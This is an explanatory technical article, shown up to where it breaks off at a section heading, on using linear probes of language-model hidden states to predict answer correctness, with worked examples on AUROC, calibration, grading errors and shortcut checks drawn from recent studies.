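# Internal activation signals that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

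## Deciding answer by answer whether to rely on a model

Internal correctness signals are patterns in the numbers a language model computes while it reads a question and writes an answer. A small classifier can often use these numbers to estimate whether the answer is right. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers look for these signals because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Fluent output that is false or unsupported is usually called hallucination. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) survey detection methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They include both statements that contradict or invent facts and statements that stray from the user's instructions or documents.

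Suppose a model is right 85% of the time. Fifteen of every hundred answers are wrong, but the accuracy rate doesn't show which ones. A user who checks all hundred gains little from having the model. Checking fifteen at random will find only two or three of the errors, and without any checking the user will pass on all fifteen.

Better models have reduced this problem but not removed it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on elementary tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. The five best got 96% to 98% of the prompts right in a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get every repeat and close variant of a task right. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same set of questions every day for ten weeks. It found the answers mostly reliable, though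 some presented outdated information as current.

A trustworthy score for each answer would let a system deliver the good answers, spend more computation on the doubtful ones and pass the hopeless ones to a person. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the case where this matters most, in which an organisation runs a small model on its own hardware, for instance to keep medical records in-house, and so has no larger model to fall back on. Even with a search engine, a system still needs to decide when to search and which to trust when the results conflict with the model's own answer, as Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Whether internal signals can settle such choices for each query is an open question.

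### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer revises every token's list using information from earlier tokens, without changing the list's length. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*). Across all its layers, the model computes more than a hundred thousand such numbers for each token.

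The model uses the final list for the latest token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Two hidden states matter for predicting errors. The pre-answer state is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has generated any answer token. The answer state is the hidden state at a token of the answer, often the last. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the model computes the pre-answer state before writing "Canberra" or "Sydney", and the answer state depends on which it wrote. The model computes both states while answering, so getting them doesn't require a second run.

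None of the 4,096 numbers comes with a label. A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that turns the whole list into one probability, here the probability that the answer is correct. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the bias. For example, if the hidden state is (2, −1), the weights are (0.8, 0.5) and the bias is −0.3, the sum is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.3 = 0.8, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.69. With the same probe, the hidden state (−1, 0) gives a sum of −1.1 and a probability of about 0.25. A sum of zero gives 0.5. A real probe does the same with thousands of weights, and fitting it means finding weights that give high probabilities to the hidden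 states behind correct answers and low ones to the rest. After that, scoring a new hidden state takes only one multiplication per number and a sum, and Alkiek and colleagues found no measurable delay from this step.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the common reason for using a linear probe, which is that it is simple enough to read what a state encodes, whereas a more powerful classifier might learn to do the task itself. Even when a simple probe succeeds, it shows only that the information can be read from the state, not that the model uses it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares the probe to a stethoscope, which picks up something about the computation from outside.

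### AUROC and calibration

A probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching every correct answer with every wrong one makes six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in all but two of them, where the wrong answer at 0.8 is matched with the correct ones at 0.7 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67.

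AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores gives the correct answers 0.45, 0.35 and 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.4 and 0.15, but the AUROC is still 0.67. As probabilities, the new scores are much too low, because they are all below 0.5 even though three of the five answers are right. A probe is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. A probe can have a perfect AUROC without being calibrated, for example if it gives every correct answer 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01.

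A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Yona and colleagues describe giving a score of 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. Scoring the five answers above this way would be just as well calibrated, since three of them are correct, but their AUROC would drop to 0.5.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to fix. A developer can grade a new batch of answers, measure what share was correct at each score level, and adjust the scores to match. This adjustment preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot help a probe that ranks wrong answers above right ones. Anyone who has to act on a score wants both a reliable ranking, to know which answers to check first, and accurate probabilities, to know how likely each answer is to be wrong. The score below which an answer should be withheld is a separate choice that depends on how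 much harm a mistake would do.

### Signals that need no access to hidden states

Some alternatives to internal signals need almost no extra computation, and token probability needs the least. The model has already computed a probability for each token it wrote, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Every extra token lowers the product, which would make long answers look doubtful just because of their length, so researchers usually take an average. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71. This method requires a provider that releases the probabilities, and some services return only text. It also measures confidence in a particular wording, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split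 the probability between them even though they make the same claim.

Another option is for the user or a program to send the question and answer back to the model and request the probability that the answer is correct. This works with any chatbot and takes one short extra exchange. However, the model also generates this probability, so it is open to the same biases as the answer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. Training can make the stated probabilities better calibrated, but only developers who are able to train the model can use this method.

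Measuring agreement among repeated answers takes more computation because the model must generate each answer in full. Alkiek and colleagues found that a small model took 9.8 seconds to answer a medical exam question directly and 29.1 seconds to produce three such answers for a majority vote. If a model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and seven of the answers are "Canberra", the score is 0.7. Calculating this score requires only the text output, so the method also works on closed models. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy uses these groups to measure how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

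All three of these signals come from the model being tested. If the model has learned something false, it may give the false answer with high token probability, say it is correct when asked, and repeat it every time it is sampled. Outside checking can catch that error because it brings in new information from a search engine, a trusted document, a second model acting as judge, or a person. It is also the slowest and most expensive method, and sometimes it can't be used, as when the question contains patient data that may not be shared outside the organization.

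Compared with these alternatives, a probe is fast and, if it reads the pre-answer state, can warn of a likely error before the model writes anything. But fitting one requires graded answers, and recording hidden states requires access to the model's weights, which most outside users of commercial models don't have. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) argue in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that a good AUROC for a probe on its own leaves open whether the probe adds anything, since the same information may already be available from the output. They propose combining all the output signals into one predictor, adding the hidden states, and measuring the rise in AUROC. In an invented example, if the output signals together reach 0.84, the probe alone 0.85, and everything combined 0.86, the hidden states add 0.02.

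### Truth, certainty, familiarity and ease

A probe that predicts correctness may be tracking something else that tends to accompany it, such as whether the answer is true, how certain the model is, how familiar the subject is, or how easy the question is.

Yona and colleagues define a model's certainty by its consistency, so a model is confident in an answer, true or false, if it would probably give the same one when asked again. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort wrong answers into four kinds, by whether the model knows the fact and whether its certainty is high or low. They count a model as knowing a fact if it consistently answers correctly when asked directly. A signal that tracks certainty can catch only the low-certainty errors. Whether that is good enough depends partly on what counts as a hallucination. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors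 and treat a mistake that the model hedges as a hypothesis for the user to consider. In their view, a model should at least report its own uncertainty faithfully, and it needs more knowledge to avoid the confident mistakes that remain. *Not One Belief* (2026) distinguishes three measures of certainty that can give different results, namely the confidence a model puts into words, the probabilities of its tokens and the reading of a probe.

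A model can be familiar with the subject of a question and still answer incorrectly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two kinds of error. Asked to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about any such person may guess "Portland". Asked the same about Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, it may write "Chicago" because his name and that city so often occur together in its training text. The same strong association would yield a correct answer about where Obama taught law. A probe that has learned to detect familiar subjects would therefore flag the answer about Johnston but miss the error about Obama.

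*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) distinguishes how easy a question is from whether a particular attempt at it is correct, and measures difficulty by the share of other models that solve the problem. Kirin gives the example of a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever a problem is hard, and who will often be right without looking at the student. Seo and colleagues list some of the clues that would make such predictions possible without examining what the model knows about the particular question. For example, a blind guess has a good chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and a model that is strong in science and weak in history will fail more often on anything that looks like history. Relying on difficulty can also lead to too much caution. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples where a model's answers waver under small changes to a hard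 problem although its original answer was right.

On most test sets, easy questions tend to concern familiar subjects, and models tend to answer them consistently and correctly. A probe can therefore earn a good AUROC by tracking any one of difficulty, familiarity, consistency or correctness. That may be enough for a deployment whose queries resemble the test set. Which property the probe tracks matters when the four diverge, as when a model confidently states a falsehood about a famous person or slips on an easy sum. Much of the later evidence about probes depends on distinguishing these properties, and what an experiment can show depends on which answers it compares. Kirin, for example, compares a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, so difficulty cannot explain a difference in score. A probe on the pre-answer state cannot pass that test, because both answers follow the same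 prompt and so receive the same score.

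## Collecting graded answers and fitting a probe

To fit a probe, a developer needs a set of the model's answers, a mark of right or wrong for each, and the hidden states the model computed while answering. First, the developer runs the model on a few thousand questions, with the same instructions and settings it will have in use. The questions should resemble the ones users will ask, because a hospital that fits its probe on general trivia will mainly learn how the model fails on trivia, rather than on medical questions.

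Which answers the developer keeps also affects the probe. In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues asked each model the same questions ten times, drawing them from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with an answer key. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. This gives clean training examples, but it excludes questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which will be common when the probe is deployed. The developer must also decide how to treat "I don't know" replies. Gao and colleagues dropped them, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers grade answers, counts them as wrong. If refusals count as wrong, a probe can get part of its score just by recognising them, which any user can do without a probe.

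### Grading the answers

The cheapest grader is a program that compares each answer with a key. Exact matching rejects "It's Canberra" when the key is "Canberra", so many researchers use ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the key share in the same order. A common rule accepts scores above 0.3. If the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", one of the answer's six words is in the key, and the key's only word is in the answer. ROUGE-L combines these shares, 1/6 and 1, as 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or about 0.29, so the rule marks this correct answer wrong.

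Longer answers are graded even less accurately, which can make an error detector look better than it is. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a detector based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.852 on answers from Mistral-7B, an open model, when ROUGE-L was used to grade them. When a second language model graded the answers, the same detector got 0.584. Repeating the sentences of each answer four times, which adds no information, raised the ROUGE-L result from 0.852 to 0.964.

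A judge model handles differences in wording better, but its accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human grades for 900 answers and compared them with the grades of seven judge models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human graders reached 0.81 on a shared subset. When a prompt told the judges to look for anything in an answer that the key did not support, GPT-5.4 reached only 0.31 on the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, because it marked 110 good answers wrong (and one bad answer right). Most judges had a milder form of the same bias. If the key is "Canberra", such a judge may reject "Canberra, founded in 1913", even though the added detail is true. A prompt that counted only contradictions and false details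 raised GPT-5.4's agreement to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement rose only from 0.71 to 0.76, so a developer can't assume that every strong judge will apply the intended standard. Valjakka and colleagues advise checking the automatic labels against a small human-graded sample.

The answer key can be incomplete. Seo and colleagues give the example of Daniel Bernoulli, whose field one dataset lists only as physics, so the answer "mathematics" would count as a hallucination.

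Random grading errors mostly make a probe look worse than it is. If a grader flips 10% of the labels at random in a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even a perfect probe will score 0.90. Systematic errors are more dangerous. A probe can learn that the grader tends to mark long answers, or answers to questions about people's professions, as wrong, and this will raise its score on a test set labelled by the same grader.

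### From hidden states to a tested probe

Before fitting a probe, the developer divides the questions into training, validation and test sets. All answers to one question must go into the same set. If the model answered each question ten times, all ten answers share one pre-answer state. If those answers are split between the training and test sets, the probe can do well on the test by reproducing a label from training. Reworded copies of a question cause the same problem.

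The developer then stores the hidden states. For 10,000 answers from a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, storing one token position from every layer takes about 2.6 gigabytes, so it is practical to keep all the layers and choose among them later. The token position should play the same role in every example. If right answers tend to end in a full stop and wrong ones tend to get cut off, a probe on the last token may learn to detect punctuation instead of correctness.

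To choose the layer and token position, the developer fits a probe for each candidate on the training set and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the validation set. Making this choice on the test set inflates the result. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80, and sampling error in a 400-question test typically shifts each measured value by 0.02. If these errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.84. The errors for neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller.

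Fitting the logistic regression means finding the weights with the lowest total cost. Each training answer costs −ln(p) if it was right and −ln(1 − p) if it was wrong, where p is the probe's probability that it is right. A probability of 0.69 therefore costs 0.37 for a right answer and 1.17 for a wrong one. With 4,096 weights and only a few thousand answers, the fit can lower this cost by exploiting accidents of the training set. Regularisation discourages this by adding a charge for large weights:

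total cost = (sum of the costs of all answers) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The squared penalty is called L2 regularisation, and the developer picks its strength λ on the validation set. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, raised a probe's average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 just by making the penalty a thousand times stronger.

The developer then calibrates the probe. Developers often train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so if 85% of the model's answers are right in use, the probe's probabilities will be too low. If nothing else differs between training and use, adding ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, to the probe's sum corrects this and turns a score of 0.5 into 0.85. In practice other things differ too, so the developer grades a separate batch of answers to the natural mix of questions and fits two numbers to it, one that scales the sum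 and one that shifts it. Reusing the training answers for this step would make the probe look more accurate than it is.

Finally, the developer runs the finished probe on the test set once. A developer who adjusts a setting based on the result and tests again is using the test set as a second validation set.

### Supplied statements and the model's own answers

Researchers can avoid most of the grading by preparing true and false statements themselves and having the model read them. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 statements, mostly from tables, on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with 34, a value from another row. They trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the model's hidden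 states, using five subjects for training and the sixth for testing. At the best layer, its accuracy was about 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They then had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences, which three people checked on the web. The classifier's accuracy on these sentences was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer, and its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76. The most accurate layer shifted from the 20th to the 28th. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, but only 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell then raised the cut-off to about 0.88, a value they tuned on some of the new sentences, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71% at the 28th layer.

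The gap probably arises because a supplied falsehood such as "34" is surprising as well as false. The model would be unlikely to write it, so a classifier can score well by detecting surprise. OPT-6.7b wrote its own sentences by taking the most probable token at every step, so its errors were plausible. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the classifier was labeling any plausible sentence as true. They also note that the generated sentences were vaguer. For example, the judges marked as false a claim that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day, though it holds in winter. A deployed probe has to catch the errors its model actually makes, so a high score on supplied statements is weak evidence that it will work.

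### The mean-shift direction

Lee and colleagues also used supplied text to study how complicated a probe needs to be. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets of paired correct and incorrect replies, and recorded the hidden state at the last token.

The simplest candidate uses only the two averages. Take the average hidden state of the incorrect replies and subtract the average of the correct ones:

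δ = μ(incorrect) − μ(correct)

The result, δ, is the mean-shift direction. A probe with δ as its weights and no bias scores each new state. If the states for correct replies average (1, 3) and those for incorrect replies average (3, 2), then δ is (2, −1). A new state of (3, 1) scores 5, which suggests an error, and a state of (1, 4) scores −2, which suggests a correct answer.

Used alone, this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed it from every hidden state, detection fell to 0.499, which is chance. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe would have fallen to about 0.5 on almost any data. Removing δ gives the correct and incorrect replies the same average hidden state, and a logistic regression fitted to two groups with equal averages ends up with weights of zero, whatever other differences remain.

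L2-regularised logistic regression on the full state reached 0.952. Much of its gain over 0.834 comes from handling noise rather than from more complicated structure. If two numbers in the hidden state rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to correctness, a probe can subtract one from the other to cancel the noise. Linear discriminant analysis does this for all the numbers at once with weights w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the shift in the average state between correct and incorrect answers and Σ is a table of how the numbers vary together. For 4,096 numbers, that table has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. With a simplified estimate of Σ, the method reached 0.920, which closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

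None of twelve more elaborate designs beat the logistic regression. The eleven that could be scored on the same data got between 0.680 and 0.890, though Lee and colleagues built them to test ideas about the signal, and they are not the best versions of published methods. An ordinary neural network on the same layer was a fairer comparison, and it tied with the logistic regression at 0.952. All these scores call for caution because the paper describes test folds that balance correct and incorrect replies, but doesn't mention keeping all replies to a question together. TruthfulQA, one of the datasets, supplied 4,135 replies to roughly 800 questions, so near-identical replies may have ended up in both training and test data.

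The best layer differed between models, but its neighbours were nearly as good, so Lee and colleagues combine several layers instead of relying on one. They score every layer by cross-validation, which means fitting a probe on four fifths of the training data, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for scoring. They then fit a separate probe on each of the five best layers, which are usually adjacent, and average the five probabilities. The average reached 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer picked in hindsight and 0.941 for always using the middle layer.

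Lee and colleagues limit their claims to paired examples, and their small pilot shows why. On paired examples from TruthfulQA, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.943. When they applied the mean-shift direction from those pairs to answers the model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477. The shift in the model's own answers was almost at right angles to that direction (cosine −0.095). Developers are therefore better off fitting the probe on the model's own answers from the start.

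It is less clear whether a linear probe is also enough for free text. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) scored individual tokens in generated text, using labels for names, dates and other entities that a second model had checked by web search. Their neural probe scored higher than a linear one on long factual answers (0.953 to 0.902) and on TriviaQA (0.922 to 0.834). The linear probe scored slightly higher on medical questions (0.965 to 0.955).

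The neural probe's advantage may come from its training rather than its network. It was trained with a new loss made up of four terms, and removing one of them lowered the AUROC by 0.372, several times the probe's largest lead. The reported AUROC and accuracy are also identical to four decimal places for every probe on every dataset. Two different measures would almost never match that closely, so one of the columns is probably a mistake. A regularised linear probe remains the sensible starting point, and a more complex probe should replace it only if it does better on the same answers with equally careful tuning.

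### Whether a few neurons carry the signal

A probe may not need the whole hidden state. Each layer contains a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons, each of which contributes to the hidden state. Gao and colleagues measured the size of every neuron's contribution relative to the layer's total and fitted a logistic regression to these values. They used L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a positive weight, and they named these H-Neurons, for hallucination.

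On a balanced set of single TriviaQA answers, probes using the H-Neurons classified 70% to 84% correctly across six models, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using equal numbers of random neurons. The H-Neuron probes were less reliable on questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. Their accuracy on these questions was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

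The comparison with random neurons shows that the chosen ones are informative, but other neurons may be just as good. When several neurons rise and fall together, L1 regularisation tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily and drop the rest. To test for this, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B. Detection still worked, with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA from nine neurons. But across three question sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that was left out, and no neuron was selected for all three sets. Silencing the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The difference between the two is small, and silencing neurons that drive errors would be expected to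 raise accuracy.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar view by studying the entries of the hidden state itself, which they also call neurons. They ranked the entries separately in each of five folds, and only four of the top 20 appeared in all five lists. The best 200 of roughly 4,000 entries gave an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.950 for all of them, and even 100 random entries gave 0.840. A short list of neurons can make a compact detector, but the signal is spread widely, and reading the full state takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to discard the rest.

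### Checking for shortcuts

A probe can score well on a test by tracking something much simpler than whether the model knows the answer. Answer length is the first thing to check, because wrong answers tend to be longer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of a single answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, even when a judge model graded the answers. A developer should compute the AUROC for length on the probe's test set, then check whether the probe still separates right from wrong among answers of similar length. Lee and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61 on their paired examples, and that removing its influence changed the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003. Developers need to repeat the check on a model's own answers, which vary more in length.

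The question text alone may also be enough to predict many errors. Seo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B got nearly everything right in some subject areas of one dataset and nearly everything wrong in others. They estimate how much a probe draws on the model's own knowledge by training a second classifier only on the question's wording and subtracting its score from the probe's. The estimate is approximate because a weak text classifier will miss clues that the hidden state contains, and the difference will then count those clues as the model's knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell ran a comparable check on statements rather than questions, using BERT, an older language model. The same kind of classifier was right 54% of the time with BERT's representations of the statements, compared with 71% with OPT-6.7b's hidden states.

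The last control is to shuffle the correctness labels at random and fit the probe again. Its AUROC on held-out answers should fall to 0.5, as it did in the mean-shift study (0.500 ± 0.003). A higher value points to a leak between training and test data. Shuffling can't reveal whether the probe relies on length or subject, because it also breaks the link between those features and the labels. The most common leak occurs when the same question appears in both training and test data. Shuffling labels answer by answer can miss this leak, because repeated answers to one question then get unrelated labels. If each question's answers all share one label, the developer can instead shuffle labels between questions, so that answers to the same question still share a label. The leak will then keep the AUROC above 0.5.

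## Reading the model before it answers

Before a language model writes anything, it passes the whole prompt through its layers once. The pre-answer state comes from the end of this pass. It can reflect the question, the instructions, any documents in the prompt and whatever the model has already recalled or worked out about them. A pre-answer probe produces its score before the model writes the answer, so the score can't account for mistakes made during writing, such as a dropped minus sign in a calculation.

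This limits how well such a probe can do when the model picks its tokens with some randomness. For example, a model might get half of all questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time. Even a probe that gave every question its true success rate would have an AUROC of only about 0.74, because it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. If the model always takes the most probable token, the prompt determines the answer and the limit disappears in principle. In practice, the probe would then have to predict what the model will write, which a weighted sum is unlikely to do for a problem with many steps.

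### Training a model to predict what it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They had a model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times. A question answered correctly 20 times went into the training set as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output layer that turns the state at the question's last token into a probability, and trained it together with the whole model. Because this training changed the model, the results show that a model can learn to predict its own success. They do not show that the prediction was already present in its hidden state, which a probe could test because it leaves the model unchanged.

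Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On new trivia questions, its scores separated those it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. When it was trained on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Adding arithmetic, Python and story completion to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752, although the training still included no GSM8K problems. Calibration transferred less well than ranking, and the probabilities on new kinds of task were mostly too low.

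The score also depended on the prompt's contents. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Bad hints for mathematics problems produced lower scores than good hints, but they still misled the model to some extent.

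Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the score only measures how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different texts, using questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's scores averaged 0.463 on the questions it got right and 0.408 on those model B got right. Model B's scores averaged 0.477 on the questions it got right and 0.409 on those model A got right. General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because it would raise both models' scores on the same group of questions. But the gaps are only about 0.06, so difficulty may still account for much of the score.

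### A correctness direction from trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for the forecast in models they had not retrained. They recorded the pre-answer states of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the mean-shift direction from these states, with its sign reversed so that higher scores point to correct answers:

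w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect)

The score of a new state h is its distance along w from μ, the midpoint between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the averages are (3, 1) for correct answers and (−1, −2) for incorrect ones, then w is (4, 3), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (1, −0.5). A new state of (2, 1) scores (1 × 4 + 1.5 × 3)/5 = 1.7, which puts it on the side of the correct answers. A developer who needs a probability must calibrate the score.

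They computed the direction from TriviaQA alone and then applied it to other question sets. These asked for the countries of cities, famous people's birth years, the winners of Olympic events, the results of simple sums, and the answers to GSM8K problems. The AUROC values were:

| Model | Trivia | Cities | Birth years | Olympics | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
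| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. It had no access to the hidden states of the model under test, yet it beat the direction on trivia for five of the six models. It did much worse on other questions. On the cities questions it reached 0.66 to 0.71, while the direction reached 0.73 to 0.88. The text classifier had probably learned which kinds of trivia each model gets wrong, which helps little on a different set of questions. The direction's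 advantage outside trivia is therefore better evidence than the trivia results that the hidden state adds information.

GSM8K is the clear failure, with values between 0.50 and 0.60. The same direction worked on simple sums, so mathematics in general can't be the reason. On GSM8K, the models had to give the final number without any working, and they got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. Getting the right answer this way depends on carrying out several steps at once, which has little in common with recalling a fact.

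A direction can also rank answers well on a new subject even when its cut-off fails there. Ministral 8B's AUROC on cities was 0.840, but with a cut-off chosen on trivia, the classifier was right only 50% of the time. Fitting both the direction and the cut-off to the cities questions raised this to 77%. Refitting for each subject takes few graded answers, since the direction worked well with as few as 160, and 2,560 were enough to match the full set of 48,540.

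Some of the models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt pushed for an answer. These questions scored lowest, below those the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction measures confidence. Their most extreme examples fit this interpretation. For Mistral 7B, the top-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of the top-scoring errors put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. A signal that tracks familiarity would produce the same pattern, because Milne is famous even though the model got his birth year wrong.

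All of these results come from one layer per model. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a probe at every layer and averages the scores. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the averaged score predicted errors in six models' own answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81. A competing method that read the complete answer reached only 0.52 to 0.61, so waiting for the answer does not guarantee a better score. HalluTracer's higher results, up to 0.99, come from judging statements supplied in the prompt, which is easier than predicting a model's own mistakes.

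### Whether the question text would do as well

A pre-answer probe reads a state computed entirely from the prompt, so a natural baseline is a classifier that reads the prompt directly. Kirin found that simple features of the question were about as good as hidden states at predicting which questions the model would answer correctly.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested probes on three small models and compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only the question's words, length, year, subject and expected difficulty. A model does badly on events after its training data ends, so a probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei therefore wrote 784 questions, including some about obscure older facts that the model is likely to get wrong even though they predate the cut-off.

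For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate. The comparison slightly favours the probe because Kazei reports the probe's best result from 29 layers.

Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result. On balanced samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, its probe beat the text classifiers by 21 to 25 points. About 83% of that margin remained after Kazei left refusals out of the test. When he moved the probe from one question set to another, it also kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since going from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B changed the margin by less than two points. Kazei suggests that training might. Meta trained Llama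 3 on generated refusals to questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on the other two model families describe nothing similar. If that is the cause, the strength of a pre-answer signal depends partly on how a developer trained the model, and results from one family are weak evidence about another.

Refusals are easier to predict than wrong answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 points more accurately than the text classifiers. The final layer's state just before the answer directly determines the probabilities for the first token, and this model's refusals tend to open with the same few words. Predicting a wrong answer requires anticipating content the model hasn't yet produced.

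### Mathematics and code

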